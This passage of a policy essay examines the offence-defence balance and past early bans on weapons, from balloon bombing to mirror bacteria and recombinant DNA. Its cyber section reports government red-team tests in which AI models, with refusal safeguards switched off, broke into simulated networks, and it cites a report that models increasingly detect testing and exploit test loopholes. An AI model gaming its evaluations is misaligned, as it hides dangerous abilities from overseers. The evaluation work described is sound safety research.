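Even a correct forecast may apply to only one contest. The Course Correct gives the example of a country that must spend three times as much as its mountainous neighbour to seize half the neighbour's territory. Seizing all of it might require only equal spending, because the neighbour's small population would have to defend every valley. The balance would then be 3:1 for one aim and 1:1 for the other, with the same technology and the same two countries. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore prefer to speak of "an" offence-defence balance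 rather than "the" offence-defence balance.

When two rivals can each attack the other, each direction of attack has its own offence-defence balance. In The Course Correct's example, the ratio was 3:1 when Countryland attacked Nationplace and 1:6 when Nationplace attacked Countryland. Multiplying the two ratios gives a "compound balance" of 1:2.

The compound balance equals the cost of Countryland's attack divided by the cost of its defence, multiplied by the same ratio for Nationplace. If the product is below 1, at least one ratio must be below 1, so attack is cheaper than defence for at least one country.

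The Course Correct concludes that both countries would rather attack, but the ratios alone do not establish this. Suppose Nationplace's defence costs £10 billion, which makes Countryland's attack cost £30 billion. If Nationplace could attack for £8 billion, Countryland's defence would cost £48 billion, and both would save money by attacking. If Nationplace's attack cost £20 billion instead, Countryland's defence would cost £120 billion. The compound balance would still be 1:2, but Nationplace would now prefer to defend. Countryland would still have a reason to strike first, so the situation would be dangerous either way, but predicting which country would attack requires knowing the actual costs.

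### The long-run record

Some sceptics think new technologies rarely shift the balance much. Deaths in war per head of population vary widely from year to year, but they show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without giving hackers a decisive advantage. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without any noticeable effect on biological attacks.

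One possible explanation is that most attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker needs good security. A technology that makes attack easier then helps each side attack but also makes each side harder to defend.

Defenders also adapt. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, but bodyguards responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass, and assassinations of presidents did not become common. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would buy any effective defence that cost less than the ships it saved. On this view, forecasts of disaster resemble predictions that civilisation would collapse when oil ran short, which left out the substitutes people would turn to as prices rose.

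Data on war deaths do not measure the balance directly. If attacking became much easier, a weak state might surrender without fighting, or frightened rivals might avoid war altogether, and deaths could stay the same or fall. Some technologies have shifted the balance, as when cannons made castles much less useful and machine guns helped defenders in 1914. Average war deaths are also a poor guide to how much harm individuals can do. Explosives and rapid-fire guns have greatly increased how many people one person can kill, even if wars between states are no deadlier than they were.

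Adaptation also takes time. Suppose a $1 billion defence would protect the carrier completely but takes three years to install, and each year there is a one-in-five chance that somebody sinks the ship. The chance of losing it before the defence is ready is about 49%, so the expected loss is $4.9 billion, almost five times the price of the defence. Markets may also be slow to supply defences, because when a company neglects its security, its customers often bear part of the damage.

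The long-run record is a good reason to doubt any prediction that a technology will favour attackers forever, but it is a poor guide to the next five years, the period a temporary restriction would cover.

### Testing AI models as attackers

Even if the balance is hard to predict, governments might be able to measure it as it changes. The most advanced public attempt comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests whether leading AI models can break into simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

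AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak route deliberately left for models to find.

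Two OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The table adds figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
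| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had expected the range to last much longer, and it has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts of AI's hacking ability this year. It also saw models in its ranges form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, whereas earlier models had mostly applied known techniques. The change is therefore partly qualitative, which makes it harder to project forwards.

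The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automated security controls but no people watching for intruders and responding. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, much like an attacker who already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI still regards the results as a minimum, because the models might do more with other methods or more time.

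Another evaluator, Irregular, was more cautious about the older of the two successful models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened". Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, scoring 52% against 51%, although it had improved in other areas. The lack of human defenders in Zero Energy therefore matters more, because a model that breaks in easily might still get caught.

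AISI has known about this difficulty for some time. Ghanem (2025) said in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that simpler hacking puzzles represent defensive monitoring poorly, which was one reason for building realistic ranges that include defensive tools.

Adding human defenders would make the test more realistic, but it would still measure only attack. The offence-defence balance compares the cost of attack with the cost of defence, and the $168 covers only the cost of attack. AISI tested models against a single level of defence. To estimate the balance, it would have to measure how the cost of attack changes as the defender spends more.

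Suppose the defenders spent $168 on running the same model against their own network and $2,000 on fixing the weaknesses it found. If the next successful attack cost $5,000, each extra dollar of defence would have added more than two dollars to the cost of attack. If it cost $300, each dollar would have added only six cents. AISI's result would be the same whether the outcome was good or bad for defenders.

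The test is still useful for deciding about restrictions. OpenAI rates a model's cyber risk as "Critical", its highest category, if the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal, or if it meets a similar standard for exploiting unknown flaws. AISI judged that its results support that rating for both Astra models. A conditional rule could be triggered by the same kind of evidence, but that evidence measures what attackers can do, so the rule might restrict a model that helps defenders more than attackers.

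### Evidence from defence and repair

Defenders have started to use the same models. In a two-week trial, AISI used several of them to look for misconfigured settings in a test version of its research platform, and its staff found and fixed several real problems. Such a trial shows that the models can help, but not how much harder an attack became afterwards.

Figures on repair cover far more software. By the autumn of 2026, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported these figures on 3 November and added that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. At that point the evidence seemed to favour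 defenders.

Three weeks later the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining software designed to test a company's security with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The agency said that AI had left organisations that neglect basic security with less room for error.

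These reports are compatible, because AI-assisted attacks can rise without attackers using more newly discovered flaws. But they show how quickly a conclusion about the balance can go out of date. Attacks had been rising since September, yet in early November the agency was still publicly warning that most of the danger lay ahead. Victims may take months to notice an intrusion, and some never report it, so a government that waits for statistics on attacks will always be relying on outdated information.

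The software-flaw model may leave out the weakest part of many defences, which is the failure to install repairs. An attacker does not need a zero day if a company has not installed last year's repairs. Finding and fixing a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel protects only the people who update their computers. Publishing the repairs may help attackers break into computers that have not yet been updated, since a repair shows where the flaw was.

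Defenders also have less freedom to automate than attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes a September 2026 article in which Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, explained why. An attack either works or fails, so an AI system can easily tell whether it has succeeded, but defence often has no such signal. An attacker also loses little from a failed attempt, whereas a defender works on live systems and can cause the disruption it is trying to prevent, for example by installing a fix that cuts off employees' remote access. A person therefore has to approve many defensive actions, which slows the defence down.

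Withers had anticipated part of this a year earlier. He thought AI had so far helped defenders on balance, by letting them watch more systems and respond to attacks immediately, but he gave three reasons why this might change. Mistakes by AI systems matter more to a careful defender than to an attacker who does not mind collateral damage. Systems that could carry out a whole attack without human help would make attacks faster and more useful in war. And if the best models became expensive to run, defenders might not be able to afford them for all their systems, while attackers could concentrate on one.

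The Zero Energy results bear on the last two of these reasons. Withers wrote in September 2025 that AI had shown only early signs of being able to carry out complex attacks alone, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since gone well beyond that in a simulated network. But almost any company can afford the median cost of $168, so the price of running a model is not yet a serious obstacle to testing a small network. It could become one for a large organisation, because an attacker needs only one route in, while the organisation has to find every route into thousands of systems.

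Withers does not think the outcome is settled. He expects the advantage to vary by tool, and he wants governments to fund AI research that helps defence more than attack. Chismon expects useful defensive systems to take time and research, and advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks such as summarising reports of new threats. The balance therefore depends partly on what governments and companies do while they wait, so no measurement of it can be final.

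### Biology

Measurement is much harder in biology than in cybersecurity. AISI can let a model attack a simulated network and see within hours whether it succeeded, but nobody can release a dangerous virus to find out how far it spreads. Evaluators have to judge whether a model would help with parts of the work and estimate how much difference that would make to someone who also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

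According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. This finding reflects the limits of the tests and does not establish that a novice could succeed. It also does not take defence into account.

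Tests have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often detect that they are being tested, and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A later attack on a real system can reveal a mistake in a cyber test, but in biology it might take an epidemic to reveal one.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has written that attack currently has an advantage over defence in biology, though he thinks future technology could shift the balance towards defence. One possible reason for the advantage, based on the software-flaw model, is that programmers can hope to find every flaw in a program, but there are too many possible pathogens for doctors to prepare a vaccine against each. Protection that works against many pathogens at once, such as cleaner indoor air, might overcome this problem.

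Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting for conclusive data an "evidence dilemma", which closely resembles Collingridge's. For biological weapons, waiting is unlikely to produce an acceptable way to measure attack directly. But governments can measure defence safely, for example by timing how long their laboratories take to identify an unfamiliar but harmless virus, design a vaccine against it and prepare to produce enough for everyone. If this takes many months, a new method of attack could do enormous damage before the defence was ready, even if the balance favoured defence ten years later.

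## Restrictions placed on weapons before their effects were known

Governments usually have to decide whether to restrict a weapon before they can measure how it will affect attack and defence. They have still restricted several weapons early, and missed the chance to restrict at least one. The cases are easiest to compare by what people knew at the time, what the rule covered and for how long, who could check that others obeyed it, and what happened next.

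### Bombs from balloons

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, most of the states present agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" for five years. They knew very little about war in the air. Austrian forces had floated bombs towards Venice on unmanned balloons in 1849 and done hardly any damage, and nobody had yet flown an aeroplane. The Russian delegates, who wanted the ban, said armies already had enough ways to hurt each other.

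The delegates first favoured a permanent ban. William Crozier, an American army captain, persuaded them to make it temporary. He accepted that the balloons of 1899 drifted with the wind, carried little, and would drop explosives on soldiers and civilians alike without deciding any battle. But he thought a later airship might strike the right place at a critical moment, which could shorten a war and save lives. If airships turned out badly, states would still have time to renew the ban.

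The declaration let states build airships and train crews, and forbade only the bombing. Enforcing it did not require inspectors, since any country that was bombed would know. But it applied only to wars between states that had accepted it, and Britain had not signed.

Count Zeppelin flew his first airship in 1900, and the Wright brothers flew an aeroplane in 1903. The ban had lapsed by the time a second conference met at The Hague in 1907. The delegates renewed it until the end of a third conference, but Germany, France and Russia did not sign, and the First World War prevented the third conference. Italian airmen bombed Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, and German airships began bombing Britain in 1915.

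The time limit let governments reconsider the ban, as Crozier had wanted. But by 1907 they had learned mainly that aircraft might be useful to armies. They learned what bombing does to cities from the two world wars, and the precision Crozier hoped for took most of a century to arrive. A short ban can expire just as a weapon becomes attractive and before it has done most of its harm.

### Missiles with several warheads

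In August 1968 the United States first tested missiles that could carry several nuclear warheads and aim each one at a different target. Engineers call such a missile a MIRV, after the "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles" it carries. The Soviet Union had nothing similar, and the two countries were about to begin talks on limiting nuclear weapons.

Putting several warheads on each missile lets a country attack an enemy's missiles on the ground using fewer of its own. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, a country could destroy 50 enemy missiles by firing all 100 of its own, leaving its enemy with 50. With ten warheads per missile, it could destroy all 100 by firing 20, and would have 80 left. Each side then has a reason to fire first in a crisis,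 because it could destroy the other's missiles by doing so and might lose its own if it waits. Missiles on submarines reduce this danger because an attacker cannot easily find them.

Critics of the new missiles warned of the problem before the United States deployed any, and in April 1970 the US Senate voted by 72 to 6 to urge a joint freeze on deploying strategic weapons. The two governments could also check a ban, as long as they agreed on it early. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Radar could follow a test flight in which several warheads separated, and neither side was likely to rely on such a weapon without testing it.

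The two countries could not agree on what to ban. The United States proposed a ban on testing and deployment, with on-site inspections. This would have left the Americans with a tested design and the Soviets without one. The Soviet Union refused inspections and proposed a ban on production and deployment that still allowed tests. This would have let the Soviets catch up on testing, while the Americans would have had no way to check what Soviet factories produced.

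The United States deployed its first such missiles in June 1970. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1973 and put them on larger rockets, some of which could carry ten warheads. American officials began to worry that their silos were vulnerable. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences in 1969 and 1970.

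Later governments recovered some control. A treaty signed in 1979 counted every missile of a type that had been tested with several warheads as if it carried them, so inspectors did not have to look inside each missile. Another, signed in 1993, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it never took effect. Kissinger's regret does not prove that he could have had a ban in 1970, since each side wanted terms the other had good reason to refuse. But a ban would have been easier to negotiate before August 1968, because neither side yet had a tested design to protect.

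### Missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted a defensive technology because the United States and the Soviet Union feared that defences would lead to more offensive weapons. If one country buys 100 interceptors that each stop one warhead, its rival can cancel the effect by adding 100 warheads. When warheads are cheaper than interceptors, the rival will probably do so, and both countries will have spent money without becoming safer. The United States had developed missiles with multiple warheads partly to overwhelm Soviet defences.

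Even a weak missile shield can encourage a country to attack first. Suppose a rival has 1,000 warheads. A hundred interceptors would stop only a tenth of them if the rival attacked. But if the country with the shield struck first and destroyed 900 warheads on the ground, the interceptors could in principle stop the remaining 100. The rival might fear this and attack before it lost its missiles.

Both governments had worked on interceptors for more than a decade, so they knew that decoys and extra warheads could defeat the existing designs. They knew much less about defences in space or on ships and aircraft. The treaty nevertheless banned the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. It allowed each country two fixed sites with up to 100 interceptors each. In 1974 the two governments reduced the limit to one site each.

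The treaty had no end date, but either country could leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The two countries also agreed to review it every five years. Each could check on the other by satellite, because missile defence needed huge radars that took years to build. In 1983 the United States discovered by satellite a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to demolish the radar.

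President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying that it needed defences against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. The treaty ended in June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that it was no longer bound by the 1993 agreement on multiple warheads. But the two presidents had signed a treaty the month before to cut their deployed warheads, so no immediate arms race followed. In 2018 President Putin presented several new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as a response to the American withdrawal.

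The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, which is impressive for a restriction between hostile governments, but it is hard to say how much it achieved. The United States and the Soviet Union both added thousands of warheads while it was in force, although they might have added more without it. Demand for interceptors was also weaker than people might assume from the treaty's fame. The United States completed its one permitted site in 1975 and shut it down within months because Congress thought it was not worth the money.

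### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, permanently bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins for use as weapons. Governments already knew a good deal about such weapons. The United States had run a large programme until President Nixon ended it in 1969, and its tests had shown that aircraft could spread germs over wide areas. But scientists were only just learning to join DNA from different organisms. Because the convention covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", it banned engineered weapons before anyone could make them.

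The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto. The convention also allows germs for vaccines and other peaceful purposes, and a vaccine factory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons factory.

The Soviet government helped to draft the convention, signed it and then expanded its own programme. It hid part of the programme inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Foreign governments learned the scale of the programme only after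 one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The convention may even have made the Soviet programme more valuable, because the countries that obeyed had no such weapons. But the Soviet Union would probably have had a programme anyway, and most other states have never been caught with one. Sandberg thinks the strong taboo against biological weapons has helped to limit their spread for now, but that the risk may be growing. He contrasts them with chemical weapons, whose ban is enforced by a fairly effective organisation. Some states have still acquired and used chemical weapons since the ban.

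During the 1990s, governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and might expose commercial and defence secrets. Both objections follow from the overlap between peaceful and military biology, which already existed when the convention was signed in 1972 and has grown since.

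### Weather control and blinding lasers

Two narrower treaties look more successful. The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 forbids states from attacking each other by changing the environment in ways that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. During the Vietnam War, the United States had seeded clouds from aircraft to try to wash out enemy supply routes with heavier rain. As Sandberg notes, the technique was limited and unreliable, and nobody has developed a militarily useful way to control the weather since.

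The convention has no end date and no standing inspectors, and it allows research and peaceful uses. Checking compliance could be difficult, because a state would have to tell a man-made drought from a natural one. Nobody knows how effective the convention would be if weather weapons worked, since no state has had much to gain from breaking it.

Blinding lasers were closer to being used in war. By 1995 several armies had developed lasers that could damage eyesight, and a Chinese company was advertising one for sale. That October, states adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The protocol, which took effect in 1998 and has no end date, bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) praised it as the first time since 1868, when states outlawed exploding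 bullets, that a useful weapon had been banned before it reached the battlefield.

The protocol does not ban lasers that dazzle people temporarily or blind cameras and sensors, and armies have developed both. Sandberg says these may partly get round the rule. The protocol also has no inspectors, but an army that blinded many enemy soldiers would leave victims whom doctors could examine. Sandberg finds that states have largely supported the protocol and that interest in blinding weapons seems low.

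### Talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the convention that produced the laser protocol. In November 2026, a conference in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will instead work on an "instrument" during 2027 and 2028. States will not decide whether to make it binding until the drafting is finished.

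Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered these weapons, but most participating governments thought those laws had not been written with automated targeting in mind.

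The opponents weakened the text in stages. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three the draft called on states only to "elaborate" an instrument. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, regards the result as a process that either Russia or the United States can stop. The conference's Swiss chair called it a significant achievement, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

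The delay matters because armies are starting to use the technology. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists say drones that can choose and strike targets on their own have been used in a few conflicts, but not yet widely. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. If armies buy large numbers of these weapons before 2028 and train their soldiers to depend on them, they will have more to lose from a ban.

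Compliance with a binding rule would also be hard to check. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner might be able to convert it with new software, so an inspector in peacetime could not be sure how it would behave in a war. Rules on use, such as a ban on autonomous attacks on people, might be easier to enforce, but investigators would still need records showing whether a person had approved each strike.

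Some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating outside the CCW, so that no single country has a veto. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs did this in 1997 and 2008, writing their own treaties after they failed to get the bans through the CCW. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would still restrain many armies and might make the weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the countries most able to develop them.

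### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria would consist of molecules that are mirror images of those in ordinary living things. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) says that scientists might be able to do so in ten to thirty years. The fear is that immune systems, antibiotics and the natural enemies of bacteria would work badly against them, so they could spread through people, crops and wild animals.

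Nobody can test this fear fully without making the organism, so scientists have called for restraint on the basis of theory and experiments with the separate molecules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that 38 prominent scientists published a warning in December 2024, and that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe, some of whom had been trying to create mirror bacteria, now agree that nobody should. Ireland (2026) points out in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the European Union, the United States and China have all funded projects on mirror life, some as recently as 2019. When he wrote in July 2026, no group was known to be working on it.

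The restraint is mostly voluntary, and none of the following steps makes it illegal to create a mirror bacterium. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several American funders have confirmed that they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. In 2026 the NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly declared that such organisms "should never be created". *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) adds that the British government has committed to work on identifying and reducing the risks.

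The strictest government rule so far is a policy that the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July, which bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous. A footnote counts the creation of mirror organisms as such research. Researchers who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their work falls under the ban, and an independent body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare that it does not. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their funding and be barred from new federal money for up to five years.

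The government acknowledges that the American policy has large gaps. The policy does not forbid privately funded research, and the government says that stopping all such work would take a new law. Institutions that receive federal money must watch for and report dangerous research that others fund, but those without federal money are only encouraged to follow similar procedures. The policy generally allows work purely on computers, including the design of new organisms. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed instructions, and an earlier suspension of risky research stays in force until the new system is running.

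An older funding ban suggests how such a rule might fail. Sandberg describes a 1996 American law that stopped federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Private funders carried on, some states funded researchers to keep them from moving abroad, and work on embryonic stem cells continued around the world. But patients and companies wanted the treatments that stem cells might bring. The Carnegie Endowment says mirror bacteria seem to offer few benefits by most accounts, so private funders have less reason to replace the government's money.

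Some related research may lead to useful drugs, because mirror-image proteins can last longer in the body than ordinary ones. Stopping all work on mirror molecules could therefore deprive patients of treatments, while allowing all of it might make a mirror bacterium easier to build. At a 2026 discussion reported in *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (GESDA, 2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva science foundation GESDA, argued for a few clear, narrow limits instead of sweeping global rules. A ban on making the whole organism is narrow, but a government that waited until someone was making one might have no time left to intervene.

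The unilateralist's curse also gets worse as more laboratories become able to do the work. Ireland quotes a finding by the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and allow more kinds of people to attempt it. If each capable laboratory has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of going ahead despite the warnings, the chance that at least one tries is about 1% a year with ten laboratories and about 63% with a thousand. Voluntary restraint may therefore work well now but badly in twenty years, even if scientists remain just as opposed to making mirror life.

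### How well Sandberg's conditions fit

The table compares the cases on two of Sandberg's conditions for a successful ban, visibility and weak demand.

| Weapon | Could others see a violation? | Who wanted the weapon? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons | Yes, once someone used them | Few states in 1899, more by 1907 | The ban lapsed and states began bombing from the air |
| Missiles with several warheads | Tests, but not the number of warheads deployed | Both superpowers | No ban before deployment |
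| Missile defences | Yes | Both superpowers, with doubts about their value | Limits lasted 30 years |
| Biological weapons | Rarely | The Soviet Union and a few others | A large secret programme, but few other known ones |
| Weather weapons | Only with difficulty | Hardly anyone | Nobody developed a useful one |
| Blinding lasers | Yes, from the injuries | Few armies | Low interest, though armies developed dazzling lasers |
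| Autonomous weapons | Only with difficulty | The largest military powers | Talks continue until 2028 |
| Mirror bacteria | Less easily as the work gets cheaper | Hardly anyone | Nobody is known to be trying |

Weak demand is the explanation that best fits the results. The bans on weather weapons and blinding lasers faced little opposition, and neither has an inspection body. The great powers wanted multiple warheads and autonomous weapons, and they avoided binding limits on both. Demand can change, as it did when aircraft improved after 1899. A government that relies on weak demand has to predict how much armies will want a weapon once it works, which may be as hard as predicting the offence-defence balance.

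Being able to observe each other's compliance helps states keep an agreement they already want. The United States could see the radar at Krasnoyarsk and press for its removal, whereas it could only suspect what was happening in Sverdlovsk. But in 1970 both superpowers could observe missile tests and still failed to agree on a ban.

Sandberg's other condition, that a single body decides and enforces, fits these cases less well. The ABM Treaty had only two members, which made it easier to negotiate but also let either one end it alone. States negotiated on both lasers and autonomous weapons under the same convention, where every state has a veto. They agreed on lasers in 1995 but have not agreed on autonomous weapons after more than a decade. The difference in demand explains this better than the number of governments involved, although mistrust between the great powers has also grown since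 1995.

Some of this agreement between the conditions and the cases is circular. Sandberg drew his conditions partly from weather weapons, blinding lasers and biological weapons, so those three cannot test them independently. Balloons, multiple warheads, missile defence and autonomous weapons are better tests, and they broadly support the condition about demand. But four is a small number, and anyone judging any of these cases already knows how it turned out. For example, it is easy to conclude that nobody really wanted weather weapons now that half a century has passed without a good one being built.

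Weak demand could also explain the treaties' success. If hardly anyone wants a weapon, it will usually stay undeveloped whether or not states ban it. If armies would ignore nine out of ten unwanted weapons without any treaty, ten treaties that had no effect would appear to succeed nine times. Sandberg himself says that bans on human reproductive cloning seem to have worked simply because demand was very low. The same may be true of mirror bacteria. The technological completion conjecture implies that somebody will eventually make them, and a few decades of little interest cannot show whether that is right.

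Low demand gives less protection against mirror bacteria than against blinding lasers. A few soldiers with illegal lasers could injure many people but could not threaten everyone, whereas a single mirror bacterium that escaped and multiplied might. A state has little reason to want a weapon that would also infect its own population, but a careless scientist or a small group of fanatics might still make the bacteria. Low demand is not enough here because the ban has to stop everyone who might make them.

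The choice of cases may distort the record in both directions. Historians remember treaties, so lists like this one leave out weapons that engineers quietly abandoned and bans that diplomats suggested but never discussed seriously. Successful cheating also stays hidden. Other governments learned about the Soviet biological programme through an accident, defectors and the Soviet Union's collapse. Without those, the Biological Weapons Convention would look much more successful. Most of the treaties bind governments, so they offer little evidence about restricting companies or individuals.

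Blinding lasers come closest to a fair comparison. The protocol banned lasers meant to blind people permanently but not dazzling lasers, which use similar technology. Armies went on to develop dazzling lasers and showed little interest in blinding ones. At about the time states adopted the protocol, the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyesight. So the ban may well have changed what armies built. But armies could get much of the military benefit by dazzling an enemy for a few seconds, so they gave up very little by accepting the ban.

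## Whether early rules can be undone

The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons expired after five years, as planned. Most civilian rules have no end date, and Winter and Bullock warn that systems of regulation are "much stickier" than people expect. If they are right, a government that restricts a technology early may keep restricting it long after learning that it is safe.

Close referendums in US states offer a way to measure how long policies last. When a policy wins or loses by a few votes, the result is close to chance, so the narrow losers show roughly what would have happened if the narrow winners had failed. Among more than 800 policies put to close referendums since 1900, passing added over 40 percentage points to the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later. At least 40% of the narrow winners must therefore have lasted, which suggests that *s*, the chance in the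 earlier worked example that a government cannot lift a ban, may be large. Policies that attracted little interest outside the campaign tended to last longest.

These figures overstate lock-in, since some policies last because people still like them. Many policies that narrowly lost also went unadopted for decades. This persistence is therefore a problem for Winter and Bullock too, because a government that decides against a rule now may be unable to pass one later.

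### Recombinant DNA

The rules on recombinant DNA are the best-known case of an early restriction that governments later loosened. In 1973, scientists at a research conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers of joining DNA from different organisms. They worried, for example, that someone might accidentally make a harmless bacterium infectious. In 1974, the academy's panel asked researchers to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments thought to be riskier.

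The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these rules into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines at first bound only researchers with NIH funding, but other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

Nobody had yet shown that the research caused any harm, and the rules made it harder to find out whether it did. Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, writes in his memoir that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Scientists had to learn about the dangers mainly by doing the experiments, and the rules severely limited which ones they could do.

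The 1976 guidelines also lacked a procedure for changing them. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee that oversaw the research, argues in his foreword to the memoir that this may have been a worse fault than their strictness. Without one, a proposal to relax the rules could look like an attempt to break them. NIH added a procedure in December 1978. NIH had to publish each proposed change at least 30 days before the committee met, the committee discussed it in public, and the director then decided.

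NIH loosened the guidelines quickly after that. In January 1980 it lowered the safety requirements for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used. It lowered requirements again that November, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 altogether. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and a colleague proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. The committee preferred to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding, and NIH's April 1982 revision did so. Walters estimates that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most.

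Two circumstances made this easier. The scientists who had asked for the rules were also bound by them, so they had good reason to want them relaxed once the evidence was reassuring. NIH could also change the guidelines without a vote in Congress. In 1977 members of Congress proposed a licensing system and a total moratorium, but none of their bills reached the floor. If one had passed, NIH might have needed a new law for each change it made between 1980 and 1982.

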